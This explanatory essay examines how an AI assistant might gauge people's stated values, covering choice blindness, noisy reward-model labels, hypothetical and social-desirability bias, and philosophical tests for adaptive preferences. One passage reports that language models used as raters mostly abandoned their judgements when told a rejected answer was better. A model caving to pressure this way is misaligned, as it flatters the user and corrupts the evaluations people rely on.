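A simpler explanation is that people forget which number they circled, trust the paper, and defend what they take to be their own answer, which they could do while still holding a view. Forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the effect, as the title of *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* indicates; participants in that study detected 40.5% of 264 changes. Some people also notice a change but don't mention it. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness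 Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore chose between faces, and 37.5% of them objected to a swap at least once when it happened. The figure rose to 75% after a general question about problems at the end. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils during such experiments and report evidence of the same covert detection. An assistant therefore shouldn't take silence as agreement, and asking whether anything seems off may be enough to get people to speak up.

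*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence that people had a preference before anyone interfered. The experimenters asked 40 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs, and for three of the pairs used a card trick to hand them the face they had not chosen. When participants saw the pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap, but only 56.6% if there had been one. So the preferences were fairly steady until the experimenters led people to believe they had preferred the other face.

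An assistant could accidentally change a person's values while checking them. Suppose it wrongly notes that Ruth wants to retrain as a nurse, and reads this back to her for approval. Her approval would be weak evidence that she wanted this before, and she might come to want it because she thinks she said so.

### What unstable answers do to a reward model

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in the kind of work used to train chatbots. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better. The workers failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps. But their justification fitted the answer they had originally chosen in 34.5% of all swaps, and clearly drew on the swapped answer in only 21%. Most of the other justifications were too vague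 to trace to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Many of these workers seem to have remembered what they liked and not looked closely at the page.

In Wu's study, workers agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. This is more direct evidence about label quality than the 91% figure, which is not the share of training labels that are wrong, since ordinary rating platforms don't swap answers after the rater has chosen.

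To see how much damage wrong labels do, Wu flipped a share of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Flipping 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for the better and the worse answer shrank much faster, and halved when about 16% of labels were flipped. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

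The Bradley-Terry model helps to explain the difference. If someone picks A over B with probability p, and a share s of their answers gets flipped, the observed probability becomes

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

Ruth picked family over career 80% of the time. If one answer in six is flipped, this falls to 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 70%, and the utility gap falls from 1.39 to 0.85. A stronger preference shrinks more, with 95% falling to 80% and the gap from 2.94 to 1.39. In both cases the same option still wins, which is all that accuracy measures. Random errors therefore make a person's values look weaker and closer together than they are, but with enough data they don't change the ranking.

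Labeling errors do more harm when they cluster on close calls. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels where the two answers' scores were closest, the signal almost disappeared, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. People presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so a test that flips labels at random will tend to understate the harm.

Developers might not notice, either. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half of the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, but their scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. We should expect this even of meaningless scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

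### The same question two weeks later

Researchers can find out whether people's answers last by asking the same questions again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life to be gained and any violent crimes. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

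Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, between 6% and 20% of answers, depending on the comparison, differed from the answer that person usually gave. Someone who tossed a coin at all six showings in three sessions would depart from their usual answer about 34% of the time rather than 50%, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one. The highest rate observed was therefore more than half the rate that coin tossing would produce. People were more consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient than when the facts pulled in different directions.

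When the researchers trained a model on each person's own answers, its prediction error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

Some of the changes may have been improvements. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. If they were tired, an AI system should trust their early answers, and if they were learning, it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, and call for data on people's reasoning as well.

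People don't always know that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. So if an assistant wants to know whether someone's view has changed, it should compare dated records of what they said rather than rely on their memory.

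### Questions that cost nothing

People often say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. Economists call the difference hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) pooled 77 studies in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* and found an average excess of 21%. Other reviews report higher figures. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found that the median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, gives a factor of two. Kanya (2019) found an average factor of 3.2 across 50 papers, with individual comparisons ranging from 0.7 to 11.8. The choice of average probably explains some of the disagreement, since a few very large overstatements raise a mean much more than a median.

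If Ruth doubled every amount she named, we would still infer the same priorities. But people don't seem to exaggerate by a constant factor. The ratios range from 0.7 to 11.8, so no single correction would work, and people may well overstate their generosity more than their love of comfort.

The problem extends beyond money. Gandhi (2023) ran 20 experiments with 16,071 people, using hypothetical versions of five real-world trials of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented). The hypothetical answers consistently exaggerated what people had done in the real trials. Adding detail or complexity to the scenarios didn't reliably make the answers more accurate.

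Hypothetical answers may also be easier to sway with irrelevant information. According to *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, an arbitrary number affects the price people say they would pay only when they won't actually have to pay. Some recent studies have found no significant difference between real and hypothetical stakes, but *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) objects that their comparisons don't measure the biases that matter. For example, people with real stakes and people with hypothetical ones might name the same average price but react differently when the offer changes.

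One popular remedy, known as cheap talk, is to warn people about the bias before they answer. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) examines 12 articles that tested such warnings. Only three found them clearly effective, and four had mixed results. Making the question less hypothetical is probably better. For example, an assistant would learn more by asking Ruth whether it should write to the corner shop about a trial morning of bookkeeping next Tuesday than by asking whether she would like to do bookkeeping some day.

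### Answers meant to please or to stay safe

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. It can affect answers to even trivial questions, such as whether the position of stockings on a table influenced which pair someone chose. Ruth has more at stake, because her husband reads her messages and her neighbours have opinions about working mothers. How much she hides will depend on the topic and on who she thinks is listening, so a correction based on other people's answers may not fit hers.

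Survey researchers sometimes protect people's privacy by adding chance to their answers. Suppose 1,000 women in Ruth's town each toss a coin in secret. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly whether they want a paid job. If 650 say "yes", about 500 of them said it because of the coin. The other 150 are among the 500 or so who answered honestly, so about 30% of the women want a job. If only 10% say so when an interviewer asks them openly, roughly two-thirds of the women who want a job are hiding it from the interviewer.

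This technique, called randomised response, works because nobody can tell what any one woman's "yes" means. For the same reason, the assistant can't use it to learn whether Ruth is among those hiding something. The results can only give the assistant a reason to ask her again more carefully.

Language models used in place of human raters also behave as if they want to please. Wu had models choose between two answers, then told them the one they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models properly tested, the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

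### Checks an assistant can run

The cheapest check is to repeat a question after a few days, with the options in a different order. If Ruth changes her answer, she may have slipped, changed her mind, or had no settled view. Repeated questions also allow the designers to estimate how often she slips. If she does so on a share s of her answers, independently each time, two answers to the same question will differ 2s(1 − s) of the time. Suppose they differ 18% of the time, which makes s 10%. The designers can then undo the effect of the slips with

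p = (p′ − s) / (1 − 2s),

so that an observed 80% for family over career becomes (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 87.5%. This assumes that she doesn't remember her earlier answers and that her slips are random. Repetition won't expose a lie or a cultural script, because Ruth can give either one consistently.

Reversing the wording catches other mistakes. The assistant might ask once whether Ruth would like paid work, and another time whether she would rather not have any. If she says yes to both, she may have misread a question, have a habit of agreeing, or be torn, and the assistant can only find out which by asking a follow-up question. Changing the words as well as the direction helps further, because she may mention the bookkeeping if the new question doesn't contain the word "career". But if she is hiding a wish, she will hide it in both versions. The assistant should never reverse her recorded answers,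 since people can come to prefer what they wrongly believe they chose.

To find out what a woman hides from her husband, an assistant can ask her in private, provided it tells her truthfully who can read the conversation. If her answer changes once her husband can't see it, her audience shaped at least one of the answers. The private one is more likely to be candid, though she might still be trying to please the assistant. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because she may have been honest all along or may not believe the conversation is private.

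Asking Ruth about past cases brings in decisions in which she had to give something up. If the assistant asks "What happened when you were offered a part-time job last year?", she can answer from memory instead of guessing, as she might if asked "Would you take a part-time job?" Asking what happened is safer than asking why, because Nisbett and Wilson expect people's explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes. The assistant also can't learn from past cases what Ruth would do with options she has never had. If every job she was offered meant sixty hours a week, it can't infer much from her refusals about whether she would work three mornings a week.

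Finally, the assistant can record how sure Ruth is of each answer. Economists use certainty scales this way, to set aside or discount a hesitant "yes". It is best to ask about each answer separately. In Hall and colleagues' study, people with strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversed answers, but people who rated a particular statement strongly were more likely to notice its reversal. Low confidence is a good reason to ask again, but high confidence is less informative. People missed many reversals of even their most extreme ratings, and Nisbett and Wilson expect people to feel most certain of their reasons when those reasons are few, easy to recall and backed by an explicit cultural rule. If Ruth has learned from her town that a good mother stays at home, that may be the answer she is most sure of and has examined least.

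## What makes a sincerely reported value malformed

Suppose Ruth's answer hasn't changed after these checks. She says in private, in different words and a month apart, that she doesn't want a job, and she means it. Her report is accurate, but that doesn't establish how much weight the value deserves. Philosophers disagree about what could reduce that weight. Some look at how the person came to hold the value, some at whether the person stands by it, and others at how it affects their life.

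Three people, all of them sincere and consistent, make the disagreement easier to follow:

- Marta's father hit her whenever she contradicted him. She is now forty, and leaves decisions about money, friends and where the family lives to her husband. She says she likes it that way.
- Anselm was a barrister who hoped to become a judge. He has been a monk for fifteen years, owns nothing, obeys his abbot, and no longer wants to get ahead in anything.
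- Joel lived for rock climbing until a fall left him unable to walk. Eight years later he teaches physics and sings in a choir. He says that his life is as good as it ever was, and that he no longer minds about his legs.

Most people will find Marta's case worrying, and hardly anyone will be worried by Anselm's. Joel's case is harder to judge, because he knows what his life is like and an outsider doesn't, but the outsider may suspect that he has talked himself into liking it.

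### Preferences that change behind a person's back

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story against the kind of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

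Elster distinguishes the fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach without being aware of the change, from a Stoic who deliberately works at wanting less. He doesn't object to what the Stoic does, which he calls character planning and which can make a person freer.

Elster never settles what separates the fox's change of preference from a planner's deliberate one, and Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, finds three different answers in Elster's book. The first is that the fox's change is "purely causal", but a deliberate change has causes too. The second is that it is unconscious, but hunger also begins unconsciously, and that doesn't make the desire to eat suspect. The third is that drives reshape the fox's preferences, whereas a planner acts on a meta-preference, meaning a preference about what to prefer. Colburn challenges this with a case from the philosopher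 Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be a wife who has no such disobedient wishes. If she suppresses her reluctance, she is acting on a meta-preference, yet the reluctance looks more like her own than the wish to obey does.

Colburn's solution starts by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. An influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning it explains the person's preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. Someone who learns about the trick may still want ice cream, but from then on she either wants it for a reason of her own or regards the want as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, once the fox sees that he calls the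 grapes sour only because he can't reach them, he can't go on believing it on that basis. The influence on a planner isn't covert, because he has known the explanation for his preference all along.

Anselm passes this test if he deliberately gave up his ambition and knows why. He would fail if he had been turned down for a judgeship and only then decided that judges are vain. Elster's chapter opens with a similar remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, that the fox's conclusion would be good Buddhism if it didn't rest on an illusion about the grapes.

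Joel didn't plan the change in what he wants, so Elster's contrast counts against him. Colburn's version is more favorable to him. If Joel says that he couldn't climb, that wanting to climb made him miserable, and that he slowly got interested in other things, then the explanation for his change doesn't depend on his being unaware of it.

More surprisingly, Marta's preference could pass Colburn's test for covert influence. Suppose she learned at five that disagreeing gets you hurt, and has felt sick at the thought of it ever since. She may know this perfectly well, just as people who are afraid of dogs can often name the dog that bit them and still stay afraid. Her preference would then have a terrible cause, but not a covert one. Colburn could still fault it, because he offers freedom from covert influence only as a necessary condition for deciding for oneself, and leaves open whether there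 are others. Her preference would fail the test if she said that husbands have better judgement, and believed this only because it made her fear easier to live with.

Some people may also pass the test who shouldn't. Suppose Marta had deliberately trained herself out of having opinions at nineteen because that was the safest way to live with her husband's temper. Colburn would ask whether she approves of the character she aimed for. She might, and then she would pass. Colburn mentions a similar worry from the philosopher David Zimmerman, who doubts that Elster can distinguish character planning from conscious self-abnegation by people with dreadful options.

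### Wants that fade and wants that only go quiet

Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, complains that philosophers have lumped several psychological changes together, and separates five. Here is how each might apply to Ruth if she had stopped looking for work after forty rejections:

- She still wants a job, but now believes it is wrong for a mother to want one.
- She still wants a job, but has learned that nothing she does makes any difference, or that her wants don't count. Breakey calls this resignation.
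- Wanting a job made her unhappy and got her nowhere, so she stopped wanting it. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who advised against desires that one has little chance of satisfying.
- She has concluded that jobs aren't worth having, for her or for anyone. This is sour grapes in the strict sense, because she has changed a belief about the world to suit her situation.
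- Whenever she sees an advertisement, she rehearses everything bad about offices. The distaste covers the old wish, which would come back with the first real offer.

In the first, second and fifth cases, Ruth still wants a job. If she says "I don't want a job" in any of them, she is misreporting, even if she believes what she says, and the assistant has no malformed value to deal with.

Breakey thinks that many standard examples of adaptive preferences are really cases of resignation. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Vasanti hated the abuse and saw no point in objecting, but she had not come to prefer it. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* makes a related point about poor women in the Global South, who may prefer better conditions without actively desiring them. If an assistant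 had asked Vasanti whether she accepted her marriage, her answer would probably have differed from the one she would have given if asked whether she would rather her husband stopped hitting her.

When someone really has stopped wanting something, Breakey often sees nothing to regret, because people are happier without desires they can't satisfy and less at the mercy of whoever controls what they wanted. The process doesn't have to be as deliberate as Elster requires. Telling yourself to get over a former lover is a way of shaping your own ends, and Joel seems to have done something similar.

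Breakey holds that Hellenistic adaptation gives people reasons only about their own lives, given the options they had. It can be reasonable for Ruth to have stopped wanting a job, but if she infers that her daughters shouldn't want one either, she makes the same mistake as the fox who decides the grapes are sour. So an assistant could respect her preference when helping her plan her week, but give it no weight when her daughter asks about careers.

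### Whether the person would keep the preference

Breakey draws on the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who cares less about how someone acquired a preference than about whether they would keep it. Bruckner considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. She is now free of them and loves the game. Taking tennis away from her because of how she came to love it would only hurt her again.

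Anselm and Joel easily pass Bruckner's test, and Marta probably does too. If asked to reflect, she may say that a peaceful home matters more to her than getting her way, and that she is glad she isn't like her quarrelsome neighbours. But her father helped form the judgement she uses to examine her preference, just as Friedman's obedient wife examines her feelings about the dishes with a wish to be obedient. Colburn also requires endorsement, but adds that the reflection must be free of influences that stop it from being the person's own. This condition brings back the question of origin, which Bruckner's test was meant to avoid.

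Better information can correct some malformed values. Breakey quotes the Stoic philosopher Epictetus on girls who notice at fourteen that men value them only for the pleasure they give, and so put all their hopes in their appearance. They have adapted to a false picture of their prospects, and would presumably not endorse this value if they understood their prospects accurately. Marta might likewise reconsider after a year among couples who argue and make up.

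It is hard to say how much reflection and information the test requires. After five minutes' thought, people can endorse almost anything, including circular preferences, and nobody can have full information about every life they might have led. Any method that corrects values by reflection has to choose a standard between these two extremes.

### What the preference does to the person

Nussbaum starts instead from a list of central capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do or be, such as staying healthy, practising a religion and planning their own life. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), she accepts that many women have not wanted some of these things for themselves, but replies that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

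*The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) reconstructs a definition of adaptive preferences from Nussbaum's examples, because she never gives one. In one example, women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had no electricity, teachers or buses, and saw nothing wrong with that because they had known nothing else. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird has also adapted, but Nussbaum thinks the child is better off, since people have no right to expect to fly, whereas they do have a right to expect schooling. On the broadest definition Terlazzo considers, a preference is adaptive if it doesn't reflect the value of something on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. A narrower definition also requires that the person formed the preference without having that capability.

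Marta fails on both definitions, since Nussbaum's list includes planning one's own life and she has never had much chance to do it. Anselm passes because he could have stayed at the bar and can leave the monastery. Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee opportunities, not to make people use them, so someone may fast for religious reasons and still value being able to eat.

If mobility is a central capability, the narrower definition counts Joel's contentment with being unable to walk as malformed, because he came to feel this way while he was unable to walk. Terlazzo points out that Nussbaum's own examples all involve *unjust* deprivation. With that condition added, Joel's contentment no longer counts as malformed, because his fall was bad luck. But suppose the town hall has no ramp, and Joel has stopped wanting to go to meetings. The revised definition would count his indifference to local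 politics as malformed, which seems right.

The philosopher Serene Khader uses conditions of this kind to define adaptive preferences in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), as quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review. An adaptive preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed under conditions that don't support flourishing, and is one we believe the person might give up after examining it and living in better conditions. Khader rejects Elster's view that such preferences must be irrational or unconscious. Joel's preference isn't adaptive by this definition, because his life includes work, friends and music. Marta's is adaptive if deferring deprives her of something basic, such as medical care or any say over her own money, and if she might change her mind in a safer home. The last condition is a prediction about how she would respond to different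 circumstances, so her answers today can't confirm it.

Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, argues that slavish desires can pass the standard tests, which check whether a desire would survive full information and a sound mind. Superson proposes adding that such desires are irrational for anyone who appreciates her own equal worth. Marta fails this revised test if she defers to her husband because she thinks she matters less than he does, but passes if she thinks they matter equally and simply hates making decisions.

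This addition addresses a problem that Anselm's case poses for any test of content. He probably obeys his abbot in more matters than Marta obeys her husband, so her case can't be worse because she obeys more. Khader and Nussbaum can point to the conditions in which each of them learned to obey, but that partly judges the value by its origin rather than its content. Superson can point to their reasons for obeying. Anselm obeys because every monk follows a rule, including the abbot, and he doesn't think he counts for less.

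| Test | Marta | Anselm | Joel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the preference survive knowledge of its cause? (Colburn) | Yes, if she knows she is afraid; no, if a convenient belief hides the fear | Yes, if he planned the change | Yes, unless he now insists that climbing was never worth doing |
| Would the person endorse it on reflection? (Bruckner) | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Does it disregard a basic good the person lacked? (Nussbaum, as Terlazzo reconstructs the view) | Yes | No | Yes, unless only unjust deprivation counts |
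| Does it block flourishing, come from bad conditions, and seem open to change? (Khader) | Yes, if it costs her basic goods and a safer home might change her mind | No | No |
| Would it be irrational for someone who appreciates her equal worth? (Superson) | Yes, if she thinks she matters less | No | No |

Only Nussbaum's test classifies Marta's value as malformed without more details, and it classifies Joel's the same way unless we add a condition about injustice. The other tests depend on whether Marta knows she is afraid, why she thinks she should defer, and what she would do if she lived elsewhere, none of which an assistant can learn from the sentence "I like it that way".

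### Every value comes from somewhere

Having a cause does not discredit a value, because every value has one. A love of music may come from a parent who sang, and a belief in democracy from a school that taught it. Rejecting something merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

Colburn replies that only covert influence counts against a preference. But even covert influence may not be enough to discredit one, since Amy's love of tennis would still be hers to enjoy no matter how exploitation had produced it.

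The objection is stronger for tastes than for beliefs. If a man learns that he believes in a coming flood only because a hypnotist told him to, he loses his reason for believing it. A liking for tennis isn't a claim about the world, so a bad history can't undermine it in the same way. Many values do rest on beliefs, though. Marta may think that husbands have better judgement, and Ruth may think that her family would lose its housing if she earned anything. When an assistant learns that a value has an ugly history, it has a reason to look for such a belief and check it, but not yet a reason to reject the value.

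### Whether adaptation explains anything

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that when an adaptive preference is problematic, something other than the adaptation makes it so. The case of the child who gave up on flying supports this, since the child adapted and came to no harm. So does comparing Marta, who never wanted a say in family decisions, with a sister who wanted one but stopped after she married. Only the sister's preference changed to fit her options, but the two cases seem about equally worrying. Fear, false beliefs or the loss of something basic would explain the worry about both.

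*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies that some adaptive preferences contain a mistake of their own. For example, a driver with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior, but decides that interiors matter more when the efficient car is unavailable. The commute is just as long, so the reason for caring about fuel hasn't changed. It makes sense to buy the other car, but the efficient car's unavailability has no bearing on how much fuel efficiency matters. Bovens (1992) had earlier argued in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes doesn't.

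This reply works for a narrow group of cases. A barrister who ranks public service above quiet, fails to become a judge, and promptly reverses the ranking has made the driver's mistake. It isn't clear that Joel has, because so much else in his life changed when he fell, and Marta can't have, because she had no earlier ranking to distort. Dorsey therefore seems mostly right for an assistant's purposes. Knowing that a value is adaptive is of little use to an assistant until it also knows what is wrong with the value.

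### Whether the label insults people

Telling Marta that she has an adaptive preference sounds like telling her that she doesn't know what is good for her. In the doctoral thesis *Adaptive Preferences and Children's Options*, Terlazzo writes that critics say the concept treats adults like children.

Terlazzo's 2014 article distinguishes two kinds of respect. The first is letting people live by their own convictions, which Nussbaum's approach does because it forces nobody to use a capability. The second is recognising people as authorities on their own good, and Terlazzo thinks the approach fails to do this. A state that officially lists what makes a life truly human declares some of its citizens mistaken about their deepest convictions, even if it never interferes with them. Private individuals can disagree about such things without showing the same disrespect. An assistant that applied one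 list to millions of users would be more like the state than like a private individual.

Khader drops the claim that these people are irrational. Her definition refers to people who might change their minds after scrutiny, as any reasonable adult might. She is also wary of claims that oppressed women have absorbed a sense of inferiority. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* reports her observation that the same women often show a clear sense of their own worth when they compare themselves with their peers. Terlazzo objects that Khader still relies on an account of flourishing, which the woman concerned may reject.

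Terlazzo's own proposal is to judge the options instead of the preference. Any preference, including Marta's, can deserve full deference if the person formed it with live and valuable alternatives available. Anselm's qualifies because he gave up a career at the bar. Marta's doesn't, because she married at nineteen with no money and no other prospects, but a cousin's would if she had the same taste for deferring and also had a flat and a salary. This view is less insulting because the fault lies in Marta's circumstances, but it still requires judgements about what is good, since somebody has to decide which alternatives are valuable. The verdict on Joel also depends on whether we take his preference to be about being unable to walk, to which he had no live alternative, or about teaching physics, to which he had several.

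In *Before We Judge the Preference*, Heidarifar (2026) says that clinicians tend either to override a preference formed under constraint or to accept it at face value, and proposes three questions to ask before judging it. How did the preference come to make sense in this person's circumstances? Does the person have realistic alternatives? If not, what would have to change for other options to become livable? Suppose Marta asks her doctor for something to keep her calm around her husband. The questions would lead the doctor to ask about the marriage, which matters more than whether her wish for calm is authentic. But as Heidarifar accepts, they don't produce a single answer, and the doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe something.

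### Whether a purer value lies underneath

Values may not have an undistorted version to recover, although calling them distorted suggests that they do. It suggests, for example, that Marta would find out what she really wants if she could get rid of what her father and her town taught her.

On one speculative account, which combines neuroscience with machine learning, human values are mostly learned concepts. Inborn rewards and punishments cover things like food, shelter and pain, but leave most choices open once a person has met those needs. People guide these other choices with concepts such as loyalty, modesty or success, which they pick up from the talk around them, much as a language model picks up patterns from text. Praise and blame attach good or bad feelings to these concepts, and the feelings spread to whatever people mention alongside them. A girl who keeps hearing "good wife"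 and "quiet" together will come to feel there is something good about being quiet.

If this is roughly right, taking away everything Marta learned from other people would leave her with hunger and a dislike of pain, but no view about who should choose the house. If she came to believe that she deserves a say, that belief would be just as learned as her deference. So an assistant can't discredit a value by showing that it came from a cultural script. It would have to show another fault, such as that the value rests on a false belief or conflicts with things the person cares about more.

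People may still come to hold different values from the ones they grew up with. O'Shea (2025), in *Radical Feminism and the Politics of Desire*, draws on radical feminist thought to argue that we should take seriously the possibility that desires could change radically outside oppressive environments. That could be true even if there was no hidden desire beforehand. After some years in a different home, Marta might develop a new desire to have a say.

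The account leaves a lot out, and probably fits Ruth's town better than Marta's childhood. Marta's father taught her with pain, which works on a child who has no concept of a good wife, while the town taught her in words. If she later drops the town's idea of marriage, she may still make decisions out of fear, and she could then say truthfully that she believes husbands and wives are equal and that she would rather not argue.

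## Finding out whether trauma or cultural script produced a report

Marta can't find out what she would want if her father had never hit her, because nobody can rerun her childhood. Researchers instead compare people who have lived through different things, or the same people before and after something changed. When the answers differ, the experience may have changed what people value. Their values may also be the same, and the answers may differ because people feel more or less free to say what they value, have picked up a new idea of what to say, or understand the question differently. Very few studies can tell these explanations apart.

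### Widows who said they were well

In 1944, a year after famine struck Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health in Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949) reported the results, and the economist Amartya Sen made one comparison from them famous in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. For "indifferent" health alone, the vaguer complaint, the figures were 45.6% and zero.

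Sen did not think the widows were healthier. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) argues instead that people who see no prospect of a better life protect themselves from disappointment by "cutting desires to shape", and may come to accept the arrangement that deprives them. Other researchers had observed that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer about her whole family's welfare. Sen thought such perceptions could change sharply once women organised politically or took paid work outside the home.

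The Singur figures fit this account, but they are about health, not values. A widow who said she was well may have valued health as much as any widower did. She may not have known that her tiredness was treatable, or she may have known and not wanted to be a burden. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, also point out that in Indian health surveys one member of a household can answer for another, so a brother-in-law or son may have answered for some of the Singur widows.

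Sen later made a similar comparison between Indian states. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity but also the most reported illness, while Bihar, which has very poor schools and clinics, has some of the least. On this view, people with better schools and doctors are better at noticing that something is wrong with them. But researchers who compare individuals mostly find the opposite pattern. A 2009 analysis by Subramanian and colleagues, as summarised by Srinivasan and colleagues, found that Indians with no formal education had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting an illness that more educated people had. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 national survey. Within Kerala, however, an earlier study found that people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest.

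These results count against the idea that deprivation generally silences people, but they don't refute it. Suppose 10% of educated people are ill and all of them say so, while 20% of uneducated people are ill and three-quarters of them say so. The uneducated will report illness 1.5 times as often and still underreport it. To check for underreporting, clinicians would have to examine the same people who answered the questionnaire, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that nobody has yet established a reliable link between clinical examinations and questionnaire answers. The widows' silence doesn't seem to be permanent. In India's National Sample Survey of 2004, reported illness was 13% more common among older widows than among older widowers, although the widows were less likely to seek treatment.

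Some of the evidence bears more directly on values. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. That could be adaptation, or teenagers from poor families may have wanted to stay at school but thought their families needed the wages more. Khader warns against treating an outside constraint like this as a fact about someone's psychology. The chapter quotes David Clark's 2009 judgement that the available evidence "only provides limited support for the adaptation argument".

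### Cable television and wife-beating

*The Power of TV* (2009), by the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, comes closer to a before-and-after test. They used a survey of 2,700 households in 180 villages and neighbourhoods in five parts of India, repeated once a year for three years. Cable television first reached 21 of the villages during the second or third year. Interviewers asked women whether it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when he suspected her of being unfaithful or she cooked badly. After cable arrived, women accepted beating in fewer situations. They also reported more say in household decisions, and fertility fell.

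The average number of situations in which women accepted wife-beating fell by 0.16 out of six, equivalent to about one woman in six accepting it in one fewer situation. In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalysed the data and found that the decline was concentrated in a few answers. Acceptance of beating a wife who cooks badly fell by 7 percentage points, but acceptance of beating one suspected of infidelity did not fall. The share of women who rejected beating in every situation did not change either.

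They found other weaknesses as well:

- More than half of the women (53.8%) had no education, and among them the effect was close to zero.
- Jensen and Oster had described one question as being about a wife whose family failed to give the expected jewellery or money. It was really about a wife who took household money and misused it. Without this question, the decline shrank from 0.16 to 0.11 and was only marginally significant.
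- Since only 21 villages changed, the study had little power to detect effects of a realistic size, and its significant results are more likely to be false positives.

Jensen and Oster have replied at length, and a World Bank blogger compared reading the whole exchange to writing three referee reports.

Even if cable did change the women's answers, the study doesn't establish what happened to their values. A woman who had only ever seen wives beaten for bad cooking might have watched other marriages on television and come to think the beatings wrong. Another might have thought them wrong all along, and felt able to say so once people on television did. A third might have learned that modern people disapprove, and given the interviewer the modern answer. The answers changed in the same year that cable arrived, and only some of the excuses for beating lost support. Both facts make the third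 explanation a little more likely. Lower fertility is evidence against it, because it is harder to give a fashionable answer about being pregnant than about beatings, but a couple can want fewer children without changing their minds about violence.

The change in women's answers about bad cooking after exposure shows that the old answer depended on what they had seen, but it doesn't show which of the two answers is a script. Nearly everyone will prefer the new answer, but that doesn't make it the truer one. A different channel might have moved women towards accepting beating, and the data would have looked much the same with the sign reversed.

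### What Saudi men think other men think

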